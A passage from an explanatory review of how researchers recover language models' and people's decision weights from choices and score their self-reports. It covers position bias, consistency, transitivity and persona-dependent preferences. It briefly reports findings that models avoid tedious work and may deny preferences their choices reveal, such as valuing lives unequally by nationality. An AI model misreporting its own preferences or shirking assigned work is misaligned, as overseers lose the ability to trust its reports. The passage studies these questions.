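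Imprecise weights also limit the accuracy a report can reach. If weights from two halves of the data have a corrected correlation of 0.64, the expected correlation between the recovered weights and the true ones is the square root of that, 0.8. A chooser who reported the true weights perfectly would therefore score only about 0.8. For the least reliable model in *JudgeProfile*, the corresponding limit is 0.95, so imprecision can explain little of a low score. If a study reports low weight accuracy but not the reliability of its recovered weights, readers can't tell how much of the shortfall is due to errors in the chooser's report.

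### Choices and probabilities

The main studies of people and models use very different numbers of choices.

| Study | Chooser | Attributes | Choices for each set of weights | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | People | 9 | 100 | The chosen option |
| Plunkett and colleagues, instilled weights | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 50 | The chosen option |
| Plunkett and colleagues, native weights | The same two models | 5 | 100 | The chosen option |
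| Atkinson and colleagues | Qwen3 models | 5 | 16 | The probability of each option |

Beckstead cites one recommendation of at least 50 cases for four to ten uncorrelated attributes, and another that 80 or 90 is best. Those figures are for ratings, which carry more information than a choice between two options. Morris and colleagues settled on 100 choices after simulating choosers with known weights and checking how many choices it took to recover those weights. By any of these standards, 16 choices look far too few.

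Atkinson and colleagues record the probability of the model's choice as well as the choice itself. Before a language model answers, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, including "A" and "B". The researchers use the probability of "A" as a soft label. A hard label would treat a choice of A made with 98 per cent probability the same as one made with 52 per cent. With soft labels, the 98 per cent choice enters the regression twice, once as a choice of A that counts for 0.98 and once as a choice of B that counts for 0.02.

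A probability gives more information about the weights than a hard choice does. According to the logistic equation, the weighted sum equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing A, so a probability of 98 per cent gives a sum of 3.9 and one of 52 per cent gives a sum of 0.08. A hard choice of A shows only that the sum is probably above zero. If a model followed the equation exactly, the probabilities for five suitable pairs of hotels would be enough to solve for five weights. The other 11 pairs help to average out the model's departures from the equation.

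Real models do depart from it, and 16 pairs cover few of the possible combinations of five attributes. With so few choices, the penalty on large weights also strongly influences the estimates. Shrinking all the weights in proportion would not change the correlation, but where two attributes happen to vary together in the 16 pairs, the penalty tends to spread the weight between them. A model that gives 99.9 per cent probability to whichever hotel is slightly better provides little more information than a hard choice would.

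People cannot supply such probabilities, and some companies do not disclose them for their models. As a rougher substitute, Freedman and Toni asked the model each question three times and counted how often it chose A. Asking for a rating instead of a choice also yields more information per question, but a model may weigh the attributes differently when it rates options one at a time.

### Choosers who do not add

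All of this assumes that the chooser adds up weighted attributes. Morris and colleagues tested that assumption and found that the full weighted sum was the best description of only 40 per cent of their participants. The rest were better described by one or more of three shortcuts:

- Single attribute: the chooser looks at one decisive attribute and ignores the others.
- Binary weights: an attribute either counts or does not, and all those that count do so equally.
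- Binary attribute values: the chooser notes only which option is ahead on each attribute, so a lead of one decibel counts as much as a lead of thirty.

The two flats from the first section show how much the choice method can matter. Flat A is smaller, quieter and further from the station than flat B. The weights are still +50 for size, −100 for noise and −30 for the walk.

| Choice method | Flat A | Flat B | Choice |
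|---|---|---|---|
| Full weighted sum | −23 | −26 | A |
| Single attribute (noise) | −0.25 | −0.6 | A |
| Binary weights (+1, −1, −1) | −0.45 | 0 | B |
| Binary attribute values, original weights | −30 | −50 | A |

Fitting the full weighted sum to everyone can make an accurate report look worthless. A tenant might count five good features of a flat equally and say so. Because she makes a limited number of choices, the regression gives the features slightly unequal weights. Her reported weights are all the same, so their correlation with the fitted weights is undefined. If she varies her answers a little to seem less mechanical, the correlation will be near zero. The researcher would conclude that she has no insight into her policy, even though she described it correctly.

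Morris and colleagues argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s probably misjudged people's self-knowledge because they assumed that everyone used the full weighted sum. Morris and colleagues instead estimated each person's choice method along with the weights, and asked people about both. They still had to assume that each person used the same weights and method throughout and that the attributes did not interact. Failures of these assumptions add noise, so they regard their accuracy figures as lower bounds. That is usually right, but a person who describes their choices with the same oversimplification as the equation would seem more accurate than they are.

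The risk is smaller for instilled weights in models. The experimenter generated the training choices with a weighted sum, so a model that has learned them well must behave roughly as if it uses one. Nobody has taught the model a rule for its native preferences. Plunkett and colleagues fitted the same equation to choices based on those preferences, but the models may not have been using a weighted sum. A researcher could find out by also fitting the shortcuts and seeing which equation best predicts new choices, which Beckstead calls the true test between rival models of a judge.

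The equation can also go wrong on a single attribute, if more of it is good only up to a point. Suppose a model likes medium-sized flats and avoids tiny and enormous ones. A straight line fitted to those choices would have almost no slope, so the regression would give size a weight near zero, and the model's correct report that size matters a great deal would count as an error. The usual remedy is to give each level of an attribute its own coefficient. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), an audit of hotel recommendations by language models, does this for guest rating, number of reviews and price. Its main equation estimates how much, on average, changing one attribute changes the chance that the model picks a hotel. The paper also fits a logistic choice model as a second analysis.

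### What a good fit leaves open

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, found a preference of this kind. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash made-up profiles of freelance software developers and project descriptions, and asked it to rate the probability of hiring on a ten-point scale. They used every possible combination of attributes, 10,800 profiles in all, and paired each with 16 project descriptions. The model scored each of the resulting 172,800 cases three times. Because the response was a score, they used ordinary least squares instead of logistic regression.

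Too little experience lowered a candidate's score by 2.25 points, having no reputation on the platform lowered it by 1.2, and having quite different technical skills lowered it by 0.7. Candidates also scored lower if they asked for more or less than the client's daily rate. Hoffmann and colleagues could detect both penalties because they estimated a separate effect for each rate. In the model's explanations, a low rate was a possible sign of inexperience.

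Their equation accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.90). A random forest, which can capture complicated interactions between attributes, reached only 93 per cent on the same data. They conclude that the model behaves as if it applied a weighted sum, but warn that their method does not assume that it computes one. The remaining 10 per cent includes more than random variation, since the three scores differed in only 2.48 per cent of cases. Some of it comes from interactions, such as the model penalising inexperience slightly less when the candidate had an Arabic man's name than when he had a European man's.

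A high R² is weak evidence that the chooser computes a weighted sum, because a weighted sum can closely predict the results of many other processes. If more quiet always makes a flat more attractive, and more space does too, then a weighted sum of the two will predict most choices, however the chooser makes them. Hoffman gave this warning about clinical judgment when he called the fitted equation "paramorphic", a word he took from mineralogy, where two crystals can have the same chemical composition but different structures. *JudgeProfile* gives the same warning about its weights for language models.

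A tenant might reject every flat above 60 decibels and then take the largest of the rest. A regression on her choices would give noise a negative weight and size a positive one, and it would predict new choices fairly well, even though she doesn't decide by adding up weighted scores. She could describe her rule exactly if asked how she decides, but she couldn't express it by rating each attribute from −100 to 100, and her ratings would agree only roughly with the fitted weights.

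## Checking that the model has a stable preference, and that it is the model's own

A researcher needs a single set of weights to score a self-report against, so checks for consistency come before the report. Suppose a model's choices between a hundred pairs of flats show that noise has the largest weight, but size has the largest weight when the same pairs are shown in the opposite order. If the model says that quiet matters most, it is right about one set of choices and wrong about the other, and better scoring won't settle which set to use.

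The split-half comparison gives a baseline for these checks. Suppose the weights from two halves of the choices made under identical conditions correlate at 0.9. If the weights from two different wordings also correlate at 0.9, the wording made no detectable difference. If they correlate at only 0.5, the model probably weighs the attributes differently under each wording.

### Order, wording and context

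The easiest check is to swap the two options. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between pairs of questions to answer and pairs of work tasks to carry out. They randomised the order and estimated how strongly each model favoured an option for its position alone, using the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first of two work tasks by 964 points, or odds of about 257 to 1 if the tasks are equally attractive. Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second by 639 points. Models that could reason before answering had smaller biases, averaging 101 points on work tasks against 417 for the rest.

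In the logistic equation, position bias is a constant added to the weighted sum, and odds of 257 to 1 correspond to a constant of about 5.5. With the earlier weights of 2.0 on size and −1.0 on noise, the largest and quietest flat in the range scores only 3 higher than the smallest and loudest, so a model with this bias would pick the better flat about 7 per cent of the time if it came second. A researcher who balanced the order could still recover weights with the right signs, but "I nearly always take the first one" would describe this model's choices better than "size matters most to me".

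A researcher can't measure the bias once and subtract it everywhere, because it can change direction. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards the second option when choosing between two questions, but towards the first when choosing between two work tasks.

The order of the attributes can matter too. To check, the researcher moves noise from the top row of the table to the bottom and fits the weights again. If noise loses weight when it moves down, some of its weight came from its position. Shuffling the rows, as Morris and colleagues did with people, stops this effect from favouring any one attribute, but the researcher has to compare the orders to measure its size.

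Rewording is harder to control because it can change the option itself. Wang and colleagues found that models prefer to answer well-written questions, so a model may reject an option because of its clumsy wording rather than its subject. Rewording the instructions, or both options in the same way, is safer, provided the attribute values stay the same.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, changed the context as well. They wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and gave models ten paraphrases of each. They then gave the models concrete scenarios. In one, an autonomous car will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one other person (two in a second version). They compared how often a model endorsed a principle in general with how often its choices followed that principle. The average gap was 0.371 for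 GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, where 0 means no change and 1 means complete reversal. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 reversed completely.

These gaps are large, but some of them may not be contradictions. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness above financial success when they choose a partner. In the scenario, the model plays a man called Peter and chooses between a better-looking woman and a better-paid one. Someone can believe that most people care more about looks and still prefer the better-paid woman. The results show that the models' answers depend on context, but they are weaker evidence that the models misdescribe their own preferences.

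Some changes in context should change the model's choice. If a tenant mentions that she is deaf, the model has good reason to give noise less weight. A shift is worrying when nothing in the new context justifies it, such as when the choice changes because the same figures are presented in prose instead of a table.

### Ratings and choices

People's preferences also depend on how the question is asked. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many people chose the likelier bet but put a higher price on the other, a pattern psychologists call preference reversal. A common explanation is that people give more weight to the size of the prize when setting a price, because both are in money. If so, the same person's weights differ between choosing and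 pricing.

Lee and Hare (2021), in *Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions*, reached a similar conclusion about snack foods. They reanalysed six datasets in which people evaluated snacks one at a time and also chose between pairs. Statistical models that kept the importance of each attribute the same in both tasks fitted the choices, response times and confidence ratings worse than models that let it vary.

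Findings like these led Slovic and others to argue that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of looking up one they already have, so how they are asked helps shape the answer. If a tenant rates the quieter flat higher but then chooses the larger one, both answers may be sincere, and there may be no further fact about which flat she really prefers. People probably don't construct every preference this way. Someone who has lived above a nightclub may already know how much she values quiet.

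Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, devised a stricter test for language models, using money as a common scale. They gave six models short descriptions of a person's tastes and asked two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels. One asked for the most the person would pay for an item. The other asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make that offer exactly as attractive as another.

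Suppose a model answers that the person would pay up to $2,000 a month for apartment A and $2,300 for apartment B. The rents are $1,800 and $2,000, so A is worth $200 more than its rent and B is worth $300 more. When the model compares the two offers directly, it should answer that B's rent could rise by $100 before the person became indifferent. If it answers $250, no single set of values can produce all three answers.

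Ford and colleagues put each question to each model 15 times and compared the averages, so that random variation would not count as inconsistency. For each model, they made 48 comparisons between the two kinds of question. The averages differed by more than chance would explain in 42 to 88 per cent of these comparisons, depending on the model. In 2 to 12.5 per cent, the model clearly favoured different offers under the two kinds of question. Ford and colleagues also looked for the set of values that best fitted all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 1.6 to 6.1 per cent of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels.

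With enough repetitions, the test for disagreement can detect a gap of only a few dollars, so clear reversals matter more. They were fairly rare, but noisy answers can hide them. Qwen 3.6 27B failed the tests least often, yet its best-fitting values missed its hotel answers by a wider margin than any other model's did. Its answers probably varied more from one attempt to the next, which would make real disagreements harder to detect.

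Ford and colleagues say that a designer needs to know whether models are less consistent than the human judgments they replace, but they did not test people. The models were also estimating somebody else's willingness to pay. Their own preferences, if they have any, may be more consistent than these estimates or less.

### Choices that go in a circle

Another check is transitivity, which means that a chooser who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The weighted-sum rule gives each option a single score, so a chooser who applied it exactly could never violate transitivity.

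Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on a list of 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two of these and asked which it would prefer, then swapped the order and pooled the answers. They assumed that the value of each outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², so that the probability of preferring x to y is

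P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a large positive difference into a probability near 1 and a large negative one into a probability near 0. If values of this kind predict a model's choices well, the choices follow a coherent order. Larger models fitted the equation better. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Random answers would produce circular triples 25 per cent of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are circular.

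This is good evidence that the largest models do not answer such questions haphazardly. It is weaker evidence that their choices would survive a change of order, because a model that always picked the first option would score 50 per cent on every pair after pooling and would look indifferent. Wang and colleagues, who did not remove the effect of position, also found fewer circular choices in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of circular choices among questions. When they left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for work tasks. With only 13 models, the latter is too weak to distinguish from no trend. They prefer the full results because a circular choice is incoherent whatever causes it. That seems right about the models' behaviour, but it leaves open whether more capable models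 have more stable preferences for the tasks themselves.

Human choices are not perfectly transitive either. Ford and colleagues cite Amos Tversky's 1969 finding that people sometimes make circular choices, but also later work showing that violations occur mostly between options of nearly equal value. Gross violations are rare once researchers allow for random variation. In experiments with gambles, people who face the same choice twice also commonly change their minds in about a quarter of cases.

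A chooser with stable weights can still contradict itself often. In the earlier example, one flat led by 0.8 and the logistic equation gave it a 69 per cent chance of winning. A chooser who followed that equation and saw the pair twice would give two different answers 43 per cent of the time (2 × 0.69 × 0.31). If we added a third flat that trailed the second by another 0.8, the choices between the three pairs would go in a circle about 16 per cent of the time. If the lead were large enough to give the better flat a 98 per cent chance, the chooser would change its answer only 4 per cent of the time. So frequent changes between closely matched flats are ordinary in people and should not count heavily against a model. Changes between very unequal flats are a better sign that the weights have shifted.

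Some choosers go in a circle without any lapses at all. Suppose someone who notices only which option is ahead on each attribute weights three attributes equally and sees these flats:

| Flat | Size | Quiet | Nearness to the station |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Second | Worst |
| B | Second | Worst | Best |
| C | Worst | Best | Second |

A chooser might compare options two at a time and pick the one that is better on more attributes. If A beats B on size and quiet, B beats C on size and nearness, and C beats A on quiet and nearness, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. Its choices are circular even though its weights are constant and it could state its rule exactly. An assessor who finds circular choices should check for this method before concluding that there is no preference to report.

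### Indifference and real consequences

Most of these tests force the model to pick one option, which can make indifference look like a preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined this problem in 24 models. They asked each model to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract. They also gave it 3,000 dilemmas in which acting on one value meant sacrificing another. They then measured the rank correlation between the two resulting rankings of the values.

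When the models had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between their general statements and their choices varied widely from one model to another. Mahajan and colleagues then let them answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and dropped those answers from the ranking. Removing these weak comparisons raised the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to zero or below.

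That fall is poor evidence of a conflict between what models say and what they choose, because some models declined so often that they left too few decisive choices for a reliable ranking. The rise is more informative. It suggests that part of the gap in earlier studies came from forcing models to state preferences they hardly had. A study of choices between flats can have the same problem if it records only which flat the model picks and not the probability it gives to each.

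Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own abstract ranking into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This improved the match between ranking and choices for a few models and worsened it for many, including the Claude models. At least with 16 values to track, most of these models did not behave like the self-binder imagined earlier, which made its choices fit its answer once the answer was in its context window.

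Wang and colleagues object to studies like Gu's for another reason, which is that nothing happens to a model that decides to swerve an imaginary car. They therefore had each model do the task it chose. In one experiment of 900 trials, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. In another experiment, each model picked one question from each of 900 pairs and answered it. In a third, it picked one professional task from each of 720 pairs and began work on it. The researchers cut off the work after 300 tokens, or small pieces of text, but the model did not know this when it chose.

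For outputs of the same length, the models usually avoided the longer task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, and strongly preferred questions written to elicit the kind of essay models produce when free to write about anything. The models' rankings of ten question categories broadly agreed, with a median correlation of 0.79 between models.

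Having the model perform the task it chose makes the choice more realistic, but it may not make the answer more sincere. Economists pay people according to their choices because people care about the money. Having to sort 160 words gives a model a reason to choose carefully only if it already cares whether it sorts them. Wang and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Zhou and Ackerman that tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work and found no reliable effect. So the experiments show that the models have a stable tendency to select some tasks over others, but they don't show whether getting the chosen task matters to the models in any further way.

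Anthropic tests task preferences as part of the welfare assessments in its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models. According to *Task Preferences*, a summary of part of the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company used pairwise comparisons of 3,600 synthetic tasks. In every model tested, the strongest predictors of preference were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task seemed. Mythos Preview favored difficult tasks more strongly than the other models did, and was the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks requiring complex, independent work. *Model Welfare*, another summary of the card, adds that the preferences Mythos Preview expressed correlated with readings of emotion concepts in its activations, and that the model was harder to nudge than earlier ones. The commentary *Opus 4.8 Part 2* notes that the card for Claude Opus 4.8 also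 covers task preferences.

A correlation with activations is useful because it does not rely only on what the model says. But Wang and colleagues point out that the system cards they reviewed cover only Claude models and five task features. The models' preference for helpful and harmless tasks is also unsurprising, since they were trained to be helpful and harmless. Their preference for difficult and independent work is more interesting, though training may have rewarded that too.

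### Whose preference is it?

A model asked to choose flats as Macbeth will show stable weights if it plays him consistently. Nothing in the play shows how much Macbeth would care about noise or the walk to the station, so the model has to supply those weights, but they belong to the character as the model plays him. Plunkett and colleagues use characters in this way to instil weights. The model then has to report its weights as the same character that made the choices. If a researcher recovers the weights from Macbeth's choices and then asks the model, out of character, what matters most to it in a flat, a mismatch is not evidence of poor self-knowledge.

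Companies train chatbots to respond as a helpful assistant, a character the model plays unless its instructions say otherwise. The assistant's preferences are the obvious candidate for the model's own, because they shape the recommendations people receive and because the assistant answers when a user asks what the model prefers. But a short instruction can replace the assistant with a character with the opposite preferences, so one could object that the assistant is just another role, the one the model plays by default.

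In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for something that stays the same when the model changes role. They estimated how much Gemma-3-27B, in its default character, liked each of several thousand tasks. They then trained a linear probe, a formula that turns the model's activations into a single score, to predict those estimates. On tasks not used to train the probe, its scores correlated with the estimates at about 0.87.

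They then applied the same probe while the model played other characters, including an evil one. The probe's scores had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil character's preferences. A probe that had only learned what the assistant likes should have done no better than −0.15, the correlation between the evil character's preferences and the assistant's. The probe also beat the equivalent baseline for the other characters. In a separate test, it scored harmless tasks above harmful ones when the model was the assistant, and harmful tasks above harmless ones when the model played the evil character.

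The characters seem to share part of the machinery that marks an option as attractive, but they do not share a set of preferences, since the machinery marks different options for each of them. Gilg and colleagues looked for an underlying set of preferences towards which all the characters leaned and found no clear sign of one. The correlation of 0.24 is also low, so the machinery they found explains at most part of how the characters choose.

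A preference that persisted across every character the model plays would have a strong claim to be the model's own, since no instruction about whom to play could remove it. The commentator in *Opus 4.8 Part 2* takes a related view, thinking more about the welfare of the underlying model than about the assistant. But persistence alone is not enough. If Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option whichever character it was playing, few people would call that habit something the model values.

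Another proposal is to count any preference that training instilled as the model's own. Training changes the model's parameters, which stay the same from one conversation to the next. When experimenters instil decision weights, they also know what the training choices contained. But training gives the model the ability to play Macbeth and the evil character as well as the assistant, so the fact that a preference came from training doesn't establish which of them it belongs to.

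Training can also teach a model what to say about itself. The commentary *Opus 4.7 Part 3* argues that another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, answers questions about its welfare as if it had learned how to answer them. If so, its answers may reflect that training and tell us little about its preferences. This is a serious problem for self-reports, but less of a problem for the preferences themselves, since people acquire many tastes from their parents and those tastes are still their own.

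An unintended preference that shows up reliably in the assistant's choices is as much the assistant's as one the developer meant to instil. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found were not trained on purpose. For instance, companies want models to do tedious work, yet the models avoid it. The researchers had no versions of the models from before the later stages of training, so they can't say which stage produced the aversion.

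The default assistant is the best of these candidates for scoring a self-report, because it makes both the choices and the report, and a researcher can test whether its preferences are stable. The resulting claim should be about the assistant. To claim that the model as a whole prefers quiet, a researcher would need similar results across many characters, and the evidence from Gilg and colleagues gives little reason to expect them.

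### Stability and self-knowledge

A system can pass every consistency check without knowing its own preferences, as a spreadsheet that scores flats with fixed weights would. A language model can also report its preferences, but the reports may be unrelated to the stable preferences behind its choices. Mazeika and colleagues estimated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright. If both claims are right, GPT-4o has a preference consistent enough to yield an exchange rate between lives, but may misreport it.

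An inconsistent model can also describe itself accurately. If its preferences change depending on whether the options appear in a table or in prose, it could report that, and the report would be more accurate than any single ranking. People do the same when they say they can't shop sensibly while hungry. The model could also report that it has no firm preference between two closely matched flats, which a forced choice would never reveal.

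Even a single report can score fairly well against unstable preferences. If the weights from tables and the weights from prose have a correlation of r, the highest average correlation that one report can have with the two sets is √((1 + r)/2). This maximum is 0.87 when r is 0.5, and still 0.71 when r is 0. So if a model's report has an average correlation of only 0.3 with the two sets, moderate inconsistency cannot explain the low score. The assessor should also ask for a separate report in each format. A model that knows how its preferences vary between formats should then score above the maximum for a single report.

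## Asking people for their weights, and how accurate they are

Once a chooser's preferences are steady enough to yield one set of weights, a researcher can ask the chooser to report those weights and score the answer. Psychologists have done this with people since at least 1960, and for much of that time most believed people describe their own weights badly. Recent studies have found much higher accuracy. Part of the difference comes from how researchers asked and how they scored the answers, so both matter when using the human figures as a benchmark for models.

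### Ways of asking

Suppose a tenant's recovered weights, on a scale from −100 to 100, are 80 for size, 40 for daylight, −20 for the height of the floor, 60 for quiet and 10 for the kitchen. She likes large, quiet flats and slightly prefers to live near the ground. The table shows how she would answer five kinds of question if she knew these weights perfectly.

| Way of asking | A perfectly accurate answer |
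|---|---|
| Divide 100 points among the attributes | Size 38, quiet 29, daylight 19, floor 9, kitchen 5 |
| Rate each attribute from −100 to 100 | Size 80, quiet 60, daylight 40, floor −20, kitchen 10 |
| Rank the attributes | Size, quiet, daylight, floor, kitchen |
| State trade-offs, with sizes from 30 to 90 m² | Going from the noisiest flat to the quietest is worth 45 m², from the darkest to the brightest 30, from the top floor to the bottom 15, and from the worst kitchen to the best 7.5 |
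| Pick a policy from a line-up | The profile with her own weights, among the profiles of other tenants |

Dividing 100 points is quick and forces the tenant to admit that some attributes matter less than others. It doesn't allow negative weights, so the researcher has to ask separately whether the tenant likes high floors or avoids them. In their review of these methods, *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, John and Edwards (1978) also suspected that dividing points draws attention to the differences between weights, when the ratios are what matter. They knew of no study that had tested this.

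Ratings let people consider one attribute at a time, but people can rate everything as very important. One remedy is to set the least important attribute at 10 and ask people how many times more important each of the others is. Our tenant would give the kitchen 10, the floor 20 and size 80. Morris and colleagues used a scale from "Didn't care about it at all" to "It completely determined my choices", and asked about direction separately. Participants in their first study found the direction question confusing. In later studies, the researchers instead showed two neighbouring values of an attribute, such as a bad kitchen and a very bad one, and asked which the participant would have preferred.

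Ranking is easier still, but a ranking contains no weights, so the researcher has to choose a formula to convert ranks into weights. One formula gives the top-ranked of five attributes 5 parts, the next 4, and so on down to 1. Another uses the reciprocals of the ranks (1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and ⅕). If the tenant ranks size first, the first formula gives it 33 per cent of the total weight and the second gives it 44 per cent, from the same ranking. John and Edwards saw little reason to prefer any one formula.

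Trade-off questions are the only ones in the table that build the range of each attribute into the answer, which keeps the chooser and the researcher from assuming different ranges. In a version called pricing out, the tenant states how much money would make up for going from the best value of an attribute to the worst. But people may have to imagine very odd options, such as a flat with the best kitchen in the city and the worst of everything else.

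All these questions except the line-up assume that the tenant can express her policy as numbers or a ranking. Some people count a few attributes equally or look at only one, so Morris and colleagues asked for the weights in three formats: a rating for each attribute, a tick beside each attribute that counted, and a choice of the single attribute that mattered most. They combined each person's answers according to how that person said they had chosen.

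Cook and Stewart (1975), in *A Comparison of Seven Methods for Obtaining Subjective Descriptions of Judgmental Policy*, tested whether the form of the question matters. Their participants judged applicants for financial aid on three attributes and applicants for graduate school on seven. The seven methods included dividing 100 points, rating attributes from 0 to 100, rating them against a "moderately" important attribute set at 100, and comparing them in pairs. According to John and Edwards, Cook and Stewart then used the stated weights to predict each person's judgments. The table shows how much of the variation in the judgments each set of weights explained.

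| Weights used for the prediction | Financial aid, 3 attributes | Graduate school, 7 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Stated weights, average of the seven methods | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Regression weights, corrected for overfitting | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Stated weights closed two thirds of the gap in predictive accuracy between equal weights and regression weights when there were three attributes, and about half of it when there were seven. Asking people to divide 100 points among the attributes worked best on average, but the methods differed little. That is reassuring for anyone comparing studies that asked in different ways, but predicting judgments is a forgiving test, because equal weights, which require no self-knowledge, explained 62 per cent of the variation in the easier task.

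### Scoring the answer

Suppose the tenant rates the five attributes from −100 to 100 and gets them only roughly right.

| Attribute | Recovered weight | Reported weight | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Daylight | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Height of floor | −20 | 10 | 30 |
| Quiet | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Kitchen | 10 | 30 | 20 |

The usual score is the Pearson correlation. If wᵢ is the recovered weight on attribute i, sᵢ is the reported weight, and w̄ and s̄ are their averages, then

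r = Σ(wᵢ − w̄)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(wᵢ − w̄)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Here the averages are 34 and 40, the top of the fraction is 3,300, and the bottom is √(6,320 × 2,000), or about 3,555, so the correlation is 0.93. The mean absolute error, the average of the last column, is 18 points.

The tenant thinks she likes high floors when she avoids them, yet the correlation is as high as 0.93. Her mistake hardly lowers it because the correlation depends on how far each weight is from the average of its own list, and the floor is lowest on both lists. The floor even contributes almost half of the 3,300. If she had reported −10 for the floor instead of 10, the correlation would still have been 0.93, but the mean error would have fallen from 18 to 14.

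The correlation also doesn't reflect the overall level of the answers. Adding 20 points to every weight she reported would have left it unchanged but raised her mean error to 26. John and Edwards make the same criticism with an extreme case. For two attributes, weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001 correlate perfectly with weights of 0.5001 and 0.4999, although someone with the first pair practically ignores the second attribute and someone with the other pair weighs both almost equally.

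The mean error, though, depends on how people use the scale. A tenant who gets every ratio right but uses only the lower half of the scale will score badly. Researchers can rescale both lists so that the largest weight is 100, but then a mistake about the largest weight distorts all the others.

A third score is the share of choices that the reported weights predict. If the flats in each pair differ independently on the five attributes, by similar amounts and with roughly bell-shaped variation, the tenant's reported and recovered weights would favour the same flat about 87 per cent of the time. Equal positive weights, which anyone could have chosen without meeting her, would match the recovered weights 74 per cent of the time, so her report adds 13 percentage points. This may be the most useful score for a letting agent, but it is a poor test of accuracy on attributes with small weights,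 because mistakes about them rarely change a choice.

It seems best to report the correlation together with the mean error and the number of wrong signs. None of these measures is very informative for a single person. With only five attributes, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant by the usual standard, so researchers average over many people or many sets of weights.

### The ceiling set by noise

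Imprecise recovered weights already keep a perfect report from scoring 1. Reports add errors of their own, because people who answer the same question twice give slightly different numbers. Reliability is the correlation that two measurements of the same thing would have. If the recovered weights have a reliability of 0.81 and the reported weights one of 0.90, and the errors in the two are unrelated, the expected correlation for someone with perfect self-knowledge is

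√(0.81 × 0.90) = 0.85

To correct an observed correlation for measurement error, the researcher divides it by this ceiling. An observed 0.54 becomes 0.54 / 0.85, or about 0.64. Measurement error therefore explains some of the apparent lack of self-knowledge, but not most of it.

Whether to correct for both sources of noise depends on the question. If the tenant says 70 on Monday and 40 on Tuesday while her choices stay the same, the inconsistency is arguably part of her ignorance, and removing it makes her look better informed than she is. Correcting only for noise in the recovered weights gives 0.54 / √0.81 = 0.60, which is the fairer figure for how far one can rely on a single answer. The figure corrected for both sources, 0.63, estimates how accurate her answers would be if the inconsistency could be averaged out.

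The correction can also mislead. It increases the uncertainty along with the correlation, and it can produce values above 1 when reliabilities are low. It assumes the errors are unrelated, but a tenant with a headache might give unusual weight to quiet in both her choices and her report, which would raise the observed correlation.

### How people got a reputation for poor insight

In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the research on stated weights and concluded that they differed seriously from the weights estimated from people's judgments. People seemed to spread their stated weights too evenly, giving too much weight to attributes that had little effect on their judgments. Nisbett and Wilson later relied on this review. In 1978, John and Edwards reviewed the same literature and some newer work, and thought that Slovic and Lichtenstein's conclusion was no longer justifiable, if it ever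 had been.

Some of the excess evenness comes from arithmetic, which is one reason to side with John and Edwards. Several early studies, including Hoffman's in 1960, measured an attribute's importance by its "relative weight", the standardised regression weight multiplied by the attribute's correlation with the judgments. When the attributes are independent, those two numbers are equal, so the relative weight is the square of the regression weight. Squaring increases the share of large weights and reduces the share of small ones. Our tenant would correctly give size 38 of her 100 points and the kitchen 5, but their shares of the squared weights are 53 per cent and less than 1 per cent. A researcher using relative weights would wrongly conclude that she underrates size and overrates the kitchen.

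In Slovic's 1969 study, two stockbrokers rated companies described by 11 attributes, each with two levels, and divided 100 points among the attributes. John and Edwards report that the points agreed closely with the size of each attribute's effect on the ratings. The points looked too even only when compared with each attribute's share of the variance explained, which depends on the square of its effect.

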